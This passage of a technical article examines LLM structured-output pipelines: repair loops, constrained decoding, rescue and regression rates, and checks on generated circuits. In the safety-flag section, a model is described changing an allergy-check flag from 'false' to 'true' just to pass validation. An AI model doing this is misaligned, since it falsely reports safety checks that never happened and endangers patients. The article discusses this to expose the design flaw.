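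Many of the repairs were probably harmless too. Of the 106 invalid records, 102 (96%) violated either a list of permitted values or a text pattern, and Shen describes these as errors of notation. For example, BD and BID both mean "twice a day", but the schema accepted only BID. Another model wrote `CPT_74140` where the schema required the bare procedure code 74140. A short table of replacements could correct such values without changing their meaning or calling the model again.

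However, the 96% figure is based on the type of rule each record broke first, and some broken rules involve more than notation. One model gave the code G0438, which belongs to a different coding system from the one the schema required. To repair this error, the model has to find another code, and it may pick the wrong one.

Shen did not evaluate whether any record was clinically correct. The validator checked only the form of a code, so it would accept a well-formed code that was for the wrong disease or did not exist. The share of correct records could therefore be much lower than the 99.0% final pass rate.

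The study also reports that 96 records went from invalid to valid and none went from valid to invalid. The second number is zero by design, because the loop returns valid records immediately and never sends them for repair. Repair could still damage other fields in the rejected records. The model was instructed to preserve clinical accuracy while fixing the named fields, but nobody compared the other fields before and after.

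The first round of repairs fixed 77 of 106 records and the second fixed 19 of the remaining 29, but the third fixed none of the last ten. At the second round's rate, it would have fixed six or seven. One likely reason is that the schema accepted no correct value for some of these records. A model gave a dosage in mg/kg/hour, a unit that includes body weight and time, but the schema allowed only mg, ml, g, mcg and "units". The model could pass only by dropping part of the unit, which would change the dose. In such a case, it is better for the loop to fail and hand the record to a person.

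The design of the loop may have contributed. Each repair prompt contained the case, the schema, the latest output and its errors, but no earlier attempts, and the models ran at temperature zero. If a model returned the same faulty record twice in a row, the next prompt and reply would be identical to the previous ones.

The list of frequencies has a similar gap. Its seven entries run from every four hours to once a day, plus "as needed". None fits a weekly drug, such as methotrexate for arthritis. If a model writes "once a day" for such a drug, the record passes validation despite a dangerous error.

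### Safety flags that must be true

Shen's schema also required its safety flags for allergy checking and drug-interaction screening to be `true`. The validator treated `false` as a value outside the permitted list, the same class of error as writing BD for BID.

Suppose a case does not mention allergies, and the model writes `false` in the field that records whether anyone has checked for them. The validator rejects the record with an error message that names the field and its required value. The model changes `false` to `true`, and the record passes. Nobody has checked for allergies between the two attempts, because the loop contains only a model and a validator, so the repair has turned a correct record into a silent error.

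Shen does not report in how many of the 54 records with a value outside a permitted list that value was a safety flag. There may have been none. Any such records are included in the 96% of failures that Shen attributes to notation, and also in the loop's successes if it repaired them.

A flag that is `true` on the first attempt is no better evidence, because the schema in the prompt already specified that only `true` would pass. Constrained decoding would be even worse, since the mask would block `false` and the log would show no rejection.

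The hospital presumably wants to stop a prescription until someone has done the checks. A schema can support this if it permits both `true` and `false`, the program or person that does the check sets the flag, and the pipeline holds back every record where the flag is `false`. Requiring the model to write `true` doesn't ensure that anyone has done the checks.

### Repair compared with constrained decoding

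A repair loop can handle many schemas that constrained decoders cannot. *Good-Enough Structured Generation* (2025) compared the two approaches on 9,558 real schemas. Popular constrained decoders covered as few as 50% of them. A model that received the validator's errors and tried again covered 95%, typically taking one to three seconds longer per schema.

*Good-Enough Structured Generation* gives several reasons for the gap:

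- Most constrained decoders rely on context-free grammars, which can describe nesting but not every rule that depends on text elsewhere in the record.
- A model's tokens do not line up with the parts of the grammar. A single token may contain both the quotation mark that ends a value and the comma after it, and some implementations handle this badly.
- A schema that combines many rules can create more possible states than the software can track.

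A validator avoids all three problems because it checks the finished text and can apply any rule a programmer can write. The result may not carry over to less common formats, because training on a great deal of JSON makes models unusually good at correcting it.

The comparison gives developers a good reason to keep a repair loop for schemas that their decoder does not support. But coverage, like a pass rate, concerns the form of the output, so the comparison does not show which approach produces more accurate values.

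### How many repairs are useful

In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) measured how much each extra repair helps on programming tasks (writing code, writing tests and translating code between languages) rather than on data records. They ran four repair tools, one of them in two versions, and a plain chat that imitates a person asking a model for corrections. Each ran with three inexpensive models and up to ten repairs per task. The table shows how much each repair raised the number of completed tasks relative to the previous step, averaged over the three models.

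| Tool and task | Repair 1 | Repair 2 | Repair 3 | Repair 4 | Repair 5 | Repair 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat, writing tests | 266.7% | 92.2% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 5.9% | 0.0% |
| CASCADE, writing tests | 14.3% | 3.1% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| INTERVENOR, writing code | 6.7% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| LDB, translating code | 31.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
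| OpenCodeInterpreter, tests in the first prompt | 4.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, no tests in the first prompt | 871.4% | 11.0% | 2.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

Most of the gain came from the first three or four repairs. The limit of three that Shen and Verma both chose therefore looks reasonable, although the plain chat still gained noticeably from its fourth repair.

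The last two rows come from the same tool and tasks. One version gave the model the tests before it wrote any code, and the other revealed their requirements only through the first failure. The 871% gain came mostly from giving the model, after that failure, information it should have had at the start. Kiecker and colleagues also found that the choice of tool and feedback affected the shape of these curves more than the choice of model did.

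They ran each configuration only once, and they note that a program can pass its tests and still be wrong. In experiments by Stroebl and colleagues, programs that passed only after many attempts were wrong more often, so the few passes gained after the fourth repair may be the least reliable.

### First attempts and completed runs in nine models

Verma stored every attempt, so the repair loop's effect can be measured. Verma tested nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic on two sets of questions: HotpotQA, which requires facts from several Wikipedia articles, and FinanceBench, which covers company filings.

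In each run, the model dealt with one question in three steps. It listed the people, places or other entities in the question, collected facts about them and then wrote an answer. Each step had its own schema and allowed up to four attempts. If all four failed, the run stopped. The results therefore come in several units:

| What Verma counted | Total | Valid or complete | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
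| All attempts, including retries | 3,997 | 2,871 | 71.8% |
| First attempts at a step | 2,896 | 2,192 | 75.7% |
| Steps, after retries | 2,896 | 2,871 | 99.1% |
| Runs of three steps | 973 | 948 | 97.4% |

All four percentages describe the same experiment, but reporting only one of them can make the pipeline look nearly perfect or quite unreliable. The two rows about steps show the effect of the retries. Validity rose from 75.7% to 99.1% because the loop repaired 679 of the 704 steps whose first attempt failed. The 97.4% figure is for runs, so it should not be compared with the 75.7% for steps.

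The averages also hide large differences between models. The next table covers the runs with the main version of the schema. A run needs at least three attempts, one for each step. The last column shows the total number of attempts, including those in failed runs, divided by the number of completed runs.

| Model | First attempts valid | Runs completed | Attempts per completed run |
|---|---|---|---|
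| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.3% | 82 of 82 | 3.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95.7% | 85 of 85 | 3.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.2% | 84 of 84 | 3.15 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94.4% | 84 of 84 | 3.17 |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.1% | 69 of 70 | 3.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.7% | 50 of 50 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 70 of 70 | 3.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.0% | 82 of 82 | 3.82 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 142 of 166 | 9.36 |

Seven of the nine models completed every run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 4% of its first attempts and Claude Sonnet 5 failed on 24%, but the completed runs alone don't show this difference. The number of attempts does, if the pipeline records it.

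Claude Haiku 4.5 is the extreme case. None of its 475 first attempts passed, but the loop eventually repaired 451 of them (95%). All 475 began with a Markdown code fence, although the prompt told the model not to use one. If the pipeline had removed the fences before validating, 261 (55%) would have passed at once. The 0% first-attempt pass rate therefore mostly reflects a formatting habit that a line of code can correct. The 95% figure is just as misleading as a description of the model, because many of these outputs had other faults at first.

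Models with similar failure rates also failed for different reasons, so a developer would need a different remedy for each. GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o each failed on 14% to 16% of all attempts. GPT-4o mini mostly wrote identifiers that broke the required pattern, Sonnet 4.6 mostly wrote texts that were too long, and GPT-4o mostly returned the schema itself instead of a record.

Verma reduced Sonnet 4.6's failures partly by changing the schema. One field allowed 250 characters, and the model's rejected texts for that field had 251 to 315. After Verma raised the length limits and rechecked the same 178 stored outputs, failures fell from 28 to 10. If the original limits served no purpose further down the pipeline, the 18 outputs that then passed had been wrongly rejected.

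Verma did not check whether the answers were correct, so any number of the 948 completed runs could have produced wrong ones. Every retry also included the error message, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of the message from the benefit of trying again.

### What the code fence hid

The fence lowered Haiku's first-attempt rate and also hid other errors. Of the 681 fenced outputs mentioned earlier, 354 (52%) also broke another rule, usually a length limit (327 cases). The parsing error didn't include these violations because the parser stopped at the first backtick, so the schema check never ran.

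This used up retries. Suppose a model puts its record in a fence and also writes a 300-character note where the limit is 250:

1. The parser rejects the first attempt, and the message reports only invalid JSON.
2. The model returns another fenced record and receives the same kind of message.
3. The model drops the fence. The schema check runs for the first time, and the message finally names the length limit.
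4. The note is still too long. The loop has no attempts left, and the step fails.

Of the 24 steps Haiku failed to complete, 23 followed this pattern, with overlong text in the same field on all four attempts. In the other, the model dropped the fence a round earlier and received the length error twice. Across all the models, 354 of the 1,101 retry messages listed only a parsing error although the record had another fault. A pipeline could avoid this by removing the fence, validating its contents and including any remaining errors in the message. Verma recommends this but did not test whether it would lead to more repairs.

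Hidden faults also distort comparisons between prompts. Verma tried two other prompts with Haiku on HotpotQA. One forbade fences in stronger terms, and the other showed an example with a fence and one without. The table gives shares of all attempts:

| | Original prompt | Stronger wording | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 64.9% | 52.4% | 50.0% |
| Fenced output | 49.0% | 33.9% | 25.0% |
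| Text too long, as logged | 14.4% | 16.4% | 22.7% |
| Text too long, including under fences | 37.8% | 30.2% | 36.9% |

The share of attempts containing an overlong text barely changed, from 37.8% with the original prompt to 36.9% with the examples (last row). Logged length errors still rose, from 14.4% to 22.7%, because the examples removed many of the fences that had been hiding them. A developer who reads only the first three rows could wrongly conclude that the examples made the model more long-winded.

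These figures don't show which prompt is best, because Verma ran the new prompts later and on different selections of questions, with 189 and 176 attempts against 1,066 for the original. Even so, any change that removes one fault may increase the logged count of another that the first had hidden, so a developer should count both before judging the change.

### Trace2World: an all-pass result with its history

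A report that everything passed is more useful if it also shows how, as *Trace2World* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does. Training AI agents to operate phone apps is hard in real apps because a mistaken tap may place an order, so the researchers' system built imitations of 50 apps from 1,570 recordings of people completing tasks in the real ones. A checker replayed each task in the imitation and compared the result with the recording. When the two differed, a repair program edited the imitation's code, for up to three rounds.

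For comparison, the researchers also built a version of the system that checked its work without the recordings. The table shows how many of the 1,570 tasks had passed after each round.

| | Checked against recordings | Checked without recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 1,171 (74.6%) | 1,294 (82.4%) |
| After round 1 | 1,432 (91.2%) | 1,467 (93.4%) |
| After round 2 | 1,535 (97.8%) | 1,539 (98.0%) |
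| After round 3 | 1,570 (100%) | 1,570 (100%) |

Both versions end with a 100% pass rate. In the version with recordings, a quarter of the tasks failed at first, and the last 35 needed three rounds. Those 35 tasks would be a sensible place to look for remaining faults.

The history alone would still mislead someone choosing between the two versions. The version without recordings passed more often on the first attempt and needed fewer repairs, but it was worse because its weaker check missed more faults. In a separate test on 200 tasks, an independent reviewer compared accepted runs with the recordings and rejected 22 of the 160 that had passed without recordings, but only 1 of the 176 that had passed with them.

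The difference carried over to real phones. Agents trained in the version without recordings improved by 17.7 percentage points in simulation but only 9.7 on real phones. Agents trained in the version with recordings improved by 16.7 points in simulation and 15.7 on real phones.

An invoice validator resembles the check without recordings, since it never sees the invoice.

Wang and colleagues also found that 233 of 1,884 edits (12.4%) broke a task that had previously passed. They detected these by replaying every affected task from the beginning after each edit, which made the repair process 1.9 times as expensive. A cheaper check that reused the later part of an earlier replay would have missed 214 of the 233. An ordinary repair loop reruns all its checks after each attempt, but no check will fail if the model changes a correct date while fixing the total.

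### How often repair fixes and breaks outputs

To measure the effect of repair on correctness, researchers need to know which outputs were right beforehand. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right*, had this information for 801 planning problems, such as how much of each product a factory should make. The model had to turn each description into equations and a program that solved them. The researchers then compared the program's answer with a known one and calculated two rates:

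- Rescue is the share of initially wrong outputs that the repair makes correct.
- Regression is the share of initially correct outputs that the repair makes wrong.

In the simplest method, the researchers asked the model to check its work, fix any errors and keep what was right. No validator filtered the outputs first, so correct ones went through repair too. They also tried longer procedures and their own system, OPT-Kraken.

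| Model and repair method | Correct before | Correct after | Rescue | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, simple request | 51.2% | 51.7% | 7.9% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OPT-Kraken | 51.2% | 65.7% | 29.9% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, simple request | 44.8% | 56.4% | 21.3% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, step-by-step request | 44.8% | 57.7% | 25.6% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, separate diagnosis, repair and audit | 44.8% | 55.8% | 26.7% | 8.4% |
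| DeepSeek V4 Flash, OPT-Kraken | 44.8% | 64.9% | 36.9% | 0.6% |

With the simple request, GPT-5.6 Sol gained almost nothing overall, because it fixed 3.9% of all outputs and broke another 3.4%. Counting only the fixes would have made the repair look successful. For DeepSeek, the procedure with separate stages fixed more outputs than the simple request but ended with a lower score, because it also broke far more.

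The balance depends on how good the outputs are to begin with. If a share *a* of them is correct, repairing everything raises accuracy only when

```
rescue · (1 − a) > regression · a
```

With GPT-5.6 Sol's rates for the simple request, the two sides are equal at a = 54.5%. If the rates stayed the same, a model already right 95% of the time would lose about six percentage points. A validator reduces this risk by sending only rejected outputs for repair. Some risk remains because a falsely rejected record may be entirely correct, and most fields in a rejected record may be right.

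OPT-Kraken rescued 163 of DeepSeek's 442 wrong outputs and broke 2 of the 359 correct ones. It first extracts the requirements and data from the problem description, then checks the equations and the program against them. If an error is local, it allows changes only to the parts that the evidence concerns. It keeps the original unless the repaired version runs and passes an audit against the description. When Wu and colleagues had it search directly for errors instead of comparing with the description, the share of wrong outputs it rescued fell from 36.9% to 12.4%, and the share of correct outputs it broke rose to 3.3%.

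A similar rule would suit the invoice loop. When the sum rule fails, the prompt could include the invoice again, point to the total and the line items, and tell the model to leave the other fields unchanged. The program could then reject any reply that changes the vendor or date.

Even the comparison with known answers missed some errors. The researchers inspected all 359 outputs that DeepSeek got right initially and found four in which the equations did not match the problem. One left out a requirement to use at least five large boxes. The best solution used six, so the answer was correct anyway. With different numbers, the same omission could have given a wrong answer.

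Wrong content is also harder to repair than broken form. In *CAUSALVERIFY*, Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026) asked models to write programs that estimate the effect of something, such as a policy, from economic data. They compared the results with reference estimates from the same data. A program could fail visibly by not running, or silently by running and giving the wrong estimate.

In a pilot with three models, researchers allowed one repair attempt for each of 136 failed programs. They told the model only whether its program had failed to run or had produced a wrong estimate. The models repaired 33 of the 100 programs that had failed to run and 8 of the 36 that had produced a wrong estimate, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the 41 successful repairs, 32 kept the same type of statistical method and fixed problems such as syntax errors or a missing library.

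A larger experiment, which gave clearer results, tested each program on 20 versions of a dataset and counted a result as correct only if both the estimate and its standard error were close to the reference. If a program had not run, the message contained the actual error. If its results were wrong, the message gave the number of versions on which they fell outside the accepted range, but not by how much or in which direction. After one repair, 22.9% of the programs that had not run gave a correct result on at least one version, compared with 7.1% of those that had run without a single correct result.

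Zhang and colleagues also found that, excluding replies that had hit the length limit, the repair got 36 of 70 programs to run, but only 16 of those gave even one correct result. The other 20, which had previously stopped with an error message, now ran normally but produced estimates that failed the comparison on every version of the data.

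## Experiments that check structure and content separately

To find silent errors, an experiment has to score the content of each output as well as its form. Two studies from September 2026 report both scores for the same outputs, one on small language models under constrained decoding and the other on circuit designs.

### Five small models under constrained decoding

In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested five open models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, small enough for consumer hardware. Each model did the same 14 tasks without constraints and then with two constrained decoders, Outlines and XGrammar. The tasks involved producing a JSON object, producing data that fits a schema, extracting data from a text such as a receipt, or calling functions, which means writing a record that tells another program what to do. The models always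 chose the most probable token, so the results contained no sampling noise.

| Model | Schema-valid, no constraints | Schema-valid, either decoder | Content score, no constraints | Content score, Outlines | Content score, XGrammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 92.9% | 100% | 0.871 | 0.929 | 0.943 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 78.6% | 100% | 0.771 | 0.929 | 0.986 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.6% | 100% | 0.777 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
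| Phi-4-mini | 92.9% | 100% | 0.929 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 100% | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Constrained decoding made every output schema-valid and raised the content score of every model that had room to improve. But much of that gain came from changes in format. On the receipt task, Qwen3-0.6B and Phi-4-mini wrote prices as text, such as "4.98" or "$4.98", and scored zero. When the decoders forced them to write numbers, both models scored full marks. Ordinary type coercion could also have converted "4.98" to a number.

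The averages fit this explanation. Each of the 14 tasks contributes at most 0.071 to a model's average content score. Without XGrammar, Qwen3-0.6B and Phi-4-mini each produced one invalid output, and each Llama model produced three. With XGrammar, each model's score rose by almost exactly 0.071 per invalid output, as it would if every invalid output had scored zero and its replacement had scored full marks.

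Constrained decoding could not fix the errors in one task, which required the model to search the web and send an email by calling a separate function for each. Qwen3-0.6B called only the search function, with or without constraints. Its output was still valid because the schema required only one call. A schema requiring two calls would have forced the model to write a second one, but could not have ensured that the email was useful. Llama-3.2-1B made both calls under XGrammar, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." This output still received full marks because the scoring program checked only that the model had called the right functions and filled in the required parameters.

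The content score can miss errors too, because only the six extraction and function-calling tasks had expected answers. Judging by the averages, the other eight were probably scored as fully correct whenever the output was valid. If so, Qwen3-0.6B's score of 0.943 under XGrammar would be 0.87 on the six tasks with expected answers.

A scoring program can also be too strict. Chavan's program initially marked 10 correct outputs as wrong over details such as the full stop in "TechCorp Inc." Chavan then ignored capitalization, spaces and punctuation when comparing values, which left 13 real failures. Ignoring punctuation would be risky for invoices, because 4.98 would match 498.

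Fourteen tasks can show that a kind of failure exists, but not how common it is. Even if a model got all 14 randomly chosen tasks right, its true error rate could be as high as 19% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Chavan wrote the tasks by hand, so that limit would not apply to a company's documents. The evidence is also weak for the paper's conclusion that the remaining errors depend on model size. Under XGrammar, the two Llama models differ by less than a tenth of one task, and Qwen3-0.6B's lower score comes mainly from the missing function call.

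### How blocking tokens can change the content

When a constrained decoder blocks some tokens, it has to rescale the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call the total probability of the permitted tokens the feasible mass. The rescaling is a division:

```
new probability = old probability / feasible mass
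```

The decoder does this one token at a time, without looking ahead, so it may choose a token that is probable only because it begins a phrase that the schema forbids.

Suppose the company adds a `status` field to its invoice schema, with the permitted values `paid` and `unpaid`. Nobody has paid the Dublin invoice yet. Without constraints, the model would fill the field with these probabilities:

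| Text | Probability | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|
| payment due | 54% | No |
| unpaid | 36% | Yes |
| paid | 6% | Yes |
| unsettled | 4% | No |

The model therefore gives 94% to answers that mean the invoice is unpaid. Now suppose that "payment due" and "paid" both start with the token `pa`, and the other two start with `un`. Constrained decoding then works as follows:

1. The first token is `pa` with probability 60% and `un` with probability 40%. Both can begin a permitted value, so the decoder blocks neither.
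2. After `pa`, the only permitted continuation is `id`. Its probability was 0.06 / 0.60 = 10%, and the rescaling raises it to 100%.
3. After `un`, the only permitted continuation is `paid`, which rises from 90% to 100%.

The result is `paid` with probability 60% and `unpaid` with probability 40%. A decoder that takes the most probable token would write `paid` every time.

A validator with independent retries rejects "payment due" and "unsettled" and accepts `unpaid` six times as often as `paid`, so 14% of accepted values are wrong instead of 60%. The numbers are invented to make the effect large. Listing the two permitted values in the prompt would make "payment due" much less likely and reduce the problem.

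Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove a result that seems to contradict this example. Constrained decoding cannot make the correct answer less probable if the schema permits that answer and the prompt and the reasoning before it stay the same. Every token of the correct answer is permitted, so at each step the decoder divides that token's probability by a feasible mass of at most 1, which cannot lower it.

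The example obeys this rule, since `unpaid` rises from 36% to 40%. But `paid` rises from 6% to 60%, because it gains all the probability that "payment due" had. In the proof, any answer in the wrong format counts as incorrect, so "payment due" is as bad as `paid`. The two differ for the company, because the validator would catch "payment due", while `paid` is a silent error that might leave the stationer without its money.

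When a model always takes the most probable token, as in Chavan's study, blocking tokens should change only outputs that would otherwise have been invalid, because blocking has no effect if the most probable token is always permitted. However, some decoders also enforce rules that the schema lacks, such as a fixed order of fields, so they can change a valid output.

### Writing a draft first

Reddy and colleagues argue that the distortion is worst when the required format is far from what the model would naturally write. In their example, the model has to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81. It would normally begin with a few words of explanation, but the schema requires it to open a JSON object and give the answer at once. Under constrained decoding it answered 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, instead of the correct answer, 14.

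Their remedy has two steps:

1. The model answers the question in free text, with no schema.
2. The same model, or a smaller one, receives the question and this draft and writes the record under constrained decoding.

With the draft in the prompt, the model gives more probability to the permitted tokens, so the decoder has less to block. Reddy and colleagues tested this on six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and four sets of mathematics and logic problems. On average, the share of outputs that were both valid and correct rose from 32.9% to 43.5%. The table shows results for four of the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MATH500, a harder set.

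| Model | GSM8K, constrained | GSM8K, draft first | MATH500, free-text draft | MATH500, constrained | MATH500, draft first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.2% | 39.0% | 24.6% | 6.0% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 49.4% | 73.9% | 45.6% | 15.0% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.6% | 91.3% | 71.4% | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 86.4% | 95.2% | 76.0% | 47.6% | 58.6% |

The second step still loses many correct answers. The 7B model solved 71.4% of the MATH500 problems in its drafts, but only 52.8% of its final records were correct. In the four models for which the paper reports this, between 16% and 27% of correct drafts led to a wrong final output, while at most 3.3% of wrong drafts led to a correct final output. Because nearly all final outputs were schema-valid, most of these losses were silent errors. A pipeline that saves the draft could look for them by comparing its answer with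 the one in the record.

The method needs two model calls, but the first is quick because it has no constraints. On MATH500, the whole run took 13% longer for the 7B model and 46% longer for the 1.5B model. With the same total number of tokens, the 1B model still improved from 6.4% to 15.8%, and the 8B model improved less, from 28.6% to 32.2%, so the gain does not come only from writing more text.

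In the timing test, 98.0% of the 7B model's outputs were valid with constrained decoding alone, but 37.8% were correct, so at least 60% were silent errors. With a draft, all the outputs were valid and 53.6% were correct.

### The dispute over format and reasoning

Researchers have debated since 2024 whether requiring a format makes models reason worse. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that models usually did worse on reasoning tasks when they had to answer in a format such as JSON, and that stricter requirements generally hurt more. JSON mode often helped on classification tasks, where the model picks from a list.

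The order of the output fields explains one of their results. In the Last Letter task, the model has to join the last letters of several names. In JSON mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer field before the reasoning field in every response, so it had to answer before it had written any reasoning.

The company .txt, which has a commercial interest because it makes Outlines, replied in November 2024 with Kurt's *Say What You Mean*. Kurt pointed out that the structured and unstructured tests had used different prompts. One JSON prompt told the model to use "the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or describing the fields. Kurt reran three tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts, and structured output came out slightly ahead on each: 78% against 77%, 77% against 73%, and 44% against 41%. These margins are small, since Last Letter has 150 questions and a four-point difference is about six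 of them.

Kurt also rescored one set of stored responses from the original experiment. A strict text pattern found the correct answer in 35% of them, the language model that Tam and colleagues had used to extract answers found it in 57%, and a more flexible set of patterns found it in 61%. The responses were the same each time, so the extraction method can change the score more than the effect researchers are trying to measure.

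Later studies separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of blocking tokens. They still disagree about the second:

| Study | Test | Does a correct answer in the wrong format count? | Effect of blocking tokens, same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Six open models, three reasoning benchmarks | Yes | −1.6 points on average |
| Reddy and colleagues | Six open models, MATH500 | Yes | −9 to −28 points |
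| Nguyen and colleagues | Six open models, Last Letter, after free reasoning | No | +3 to +6 points |

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that most of the harm came from the prompt. Merely asking for a format reduced accuracy by 3.9 points on average. Reddy and colleagues instead found that blocking tokens caused a far larger loss than the request, which accounted for at most 5.2 points. The two studies used different models, prompts and schemas, any of which could explain the disagreement.

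The third column explains much of the disagreement with Nguyen and colleagues. Constrained decoding may lose correct answers that a person or a flexible program could have read despite the wrong format. It can lose fewer usable answers when the pipeline discards badly formatted ones anyway. Reddy and colleagues also scored MATH500 by counting only outputs that were both valid and correct. By this measure, constrained decoding did about as well as a prompt that described the format, with differences from −0.4 to +3.4 points across the six models. The 14B model scored 47.0% with the prompt and 47.6% with constrained decoding. Constrained decoding hardly changed the share of correct records, but it made far more of the wrong ones valid.

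The effect of asking for JSON also depends on the model and the difficulty of the task. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, asked four models for JSON in the prompt, without blocking tokens. On easy problems, scores changed by at most four points. On hard mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without JSON, but GPT-4o mini fell from 62.3% to 34.3% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 88.7% to 52.5%.

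Lee and colleagues also tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on mathematics and found no loss, probably because their schema asked only for reasoning and an answer. Fan's 1,774-character prompt asked for several more fields, and Haiku often reached the length limit before it finished. The length limit was only part of the problem, though, because GPT-4o mini still lost 28 points when Fan quadrupled its token limit.

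The studies agree much more on the remedy, which is to let the model reason before it must follow the format. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, having the model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second call significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. Letting the model think in a hidden scratchpad before answering improved accuracy in 43 and worsened it in 11. In Fan's tests, reasoning first recovered about 80% of the accuracy Haiku had lost. When Fan forced GPT-4o mini to answer through a function call, the model wrote the arguments without reasoning first, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%.

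A single call can also combine the two stages. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) let the model write freely until it produces a chosen trigger token, and only then start to block tokens. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by more than 30% when the triggers included the opening brace of a JSON object, compared with using only the token that ends a reply, because a brace can also appear in the middle of a calculation.

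Most of these experiments test reasoning, and Lee and colleagues expect smaller effects in simple extraction. Copying a printed total from an invoice requires little reasoning, but calculating a due date from "30 days from the end of the month" requires more. A schema can allow for that reasoning by placing a field for the working before the field for the date.

### Four checks on 150 circuits

*Validation and Simulation Catch Different Errors* (Hedayati Pirouzan, 2026) applied four checks to the same outputs. GPT-4o mini designed 150 electronic circuits from requests in Persian, English or Spanish. It wrote each circuit as a record that gave every component's type (from a fixed list of 38), its value, and the nodes (connection points) its terminals were attached to. A program translated each record into a netlist, the text format that circuit simulators read, and ran it in the simulator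 ngspice. The results below are for the final records, after a repair loop.

| Check | What it requires | Circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | The right fields and only listed component types | 147 (98.0%) |
| Structure (topological validity) | A ground node, no loose connections and no short-circuited source | 124 (82.7%) |
| Simulation | ngspice runs the circuit without an error | 133 (88.7%) |
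| Components | The circuit contains the parts that the task specified | 111 (74.0%) |

More circuits ran in the simulator than passed the structural check. That alone shows that the simulator missed some structural faults, but the two checks also disagreed in the other direction:

| | Ran in ngspice | Did not run |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the structural check | 117 | 7 |
| Failed the structural check | 16 | 10 |

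Of the 16 circuits that ran despite a structural fault, 12 had exactly the right components but left one terminal unconnected. The structural check missed the problem in the seven circuits that passed it but did not run. The check counts how many terminals meet at each node, and a node between two capacitors has two, so that node passes. But capacitors block steady current, so the simulator cannot calculate a steady voltage there and stops with an error.

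Two of the three schema failures came from requests for a relay and a Zener diode, which were not on the list of types. The pipeline reported an error instead of choosing the nearest match. Hedayati Pirouzan explains that replacing the relay with a switch would drop the relay's coil and produce a circuit that runs without errors but is not the one requested. Constrained decoding would have forced the model to make such a replacement.

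Of the four checks, the component check comes closest to testing content, and it had the lowest pass rate. Its pass rate also fell the most as difficulty increased. From the easy circuits to the hard ones, the share that passed the schema check fell by 6 points, the share that ran fell by 9, and the share with the right components fell by 27. A circuit with the right components can still be connected wrongly, so the share of working circuits could be well below 74%.

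The typed records were still worthwhile. When GPT-4o mini wrote netlists directly, only 47.3% ran, compared with 88.7% for the full pipeline. The test software may have caused some of the failures in the directly written netlists, but counting every doubtful case as a success raises their rate only to 62.7%.

### A voltage divider with a loose end

A simple circuit shows what a loose connection can do. A voltage divider uses two resistors to produce a fraction of the supply voltage. Here is one with a 5-volt source and two resistors of 1,000 ohms each:

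```
Correct              Loose end
V1 in 0 5            V1 in 0 5
R1 in a 1k           R1 in a 1k
R2 a  0 1k           R2 a  b 1k
```

Each line gives a component, the two nodes it connects and its value. Node 0 is ground. In the correct version, current flows from the source through both resistors to ground. The voltage at node `a`, between the resistors, is

```
V(a) = 5 × R2 / (R1 + R2) = 5 × 1,000 / 2,000 = 2.50 volts
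```

In the other version, the second resistor ends at node `b`, which connects to nothing else. No current can flow through it, so none flows through the first resistor either. A resistor without current has the same voltage at both ends, so node `a` is at the full 5.00 volts.

When Hedayati Pirouzan ran both circuits, ngspice reported 2.50 volts for one and 5.00 for the other, with no errors or warnings. It correctly simulated the faulty circuit as written, but that was not the intended circuit. The schema check would also accept both, because `b` and `0` are both valid node names and the circuits contain the same three components. Only the structural check found the fault, by detecting that just one terminal connects to node `b`.

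### Replaying stored outputs to isolate repair

The repair loop ran whenever the structural check found a fault. Comparing one run of the pipeline with repair to one without would not isolate the loop's effect, because the model would write new circuits each time and some of the difference would be due to chance.

Hedayati Pirouzan avoided this by storing each circuit at three stages and running the same checks on all three versions: after the schema check, after an automatic step that labels the ground node, and after repair. All three versions start from the same first output, which labelling and repair cannot influence because they happen after the model has written it. Any difference between the versions therefore comes from those two steps. Replaying a stored circuit also needs no model call.

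The test used 45 of the 150 circuits, chosen to match the full set in difficulty.

| Stage | Passed the structural check | Ran in ngspice | Right components |
|---|---|---|---|
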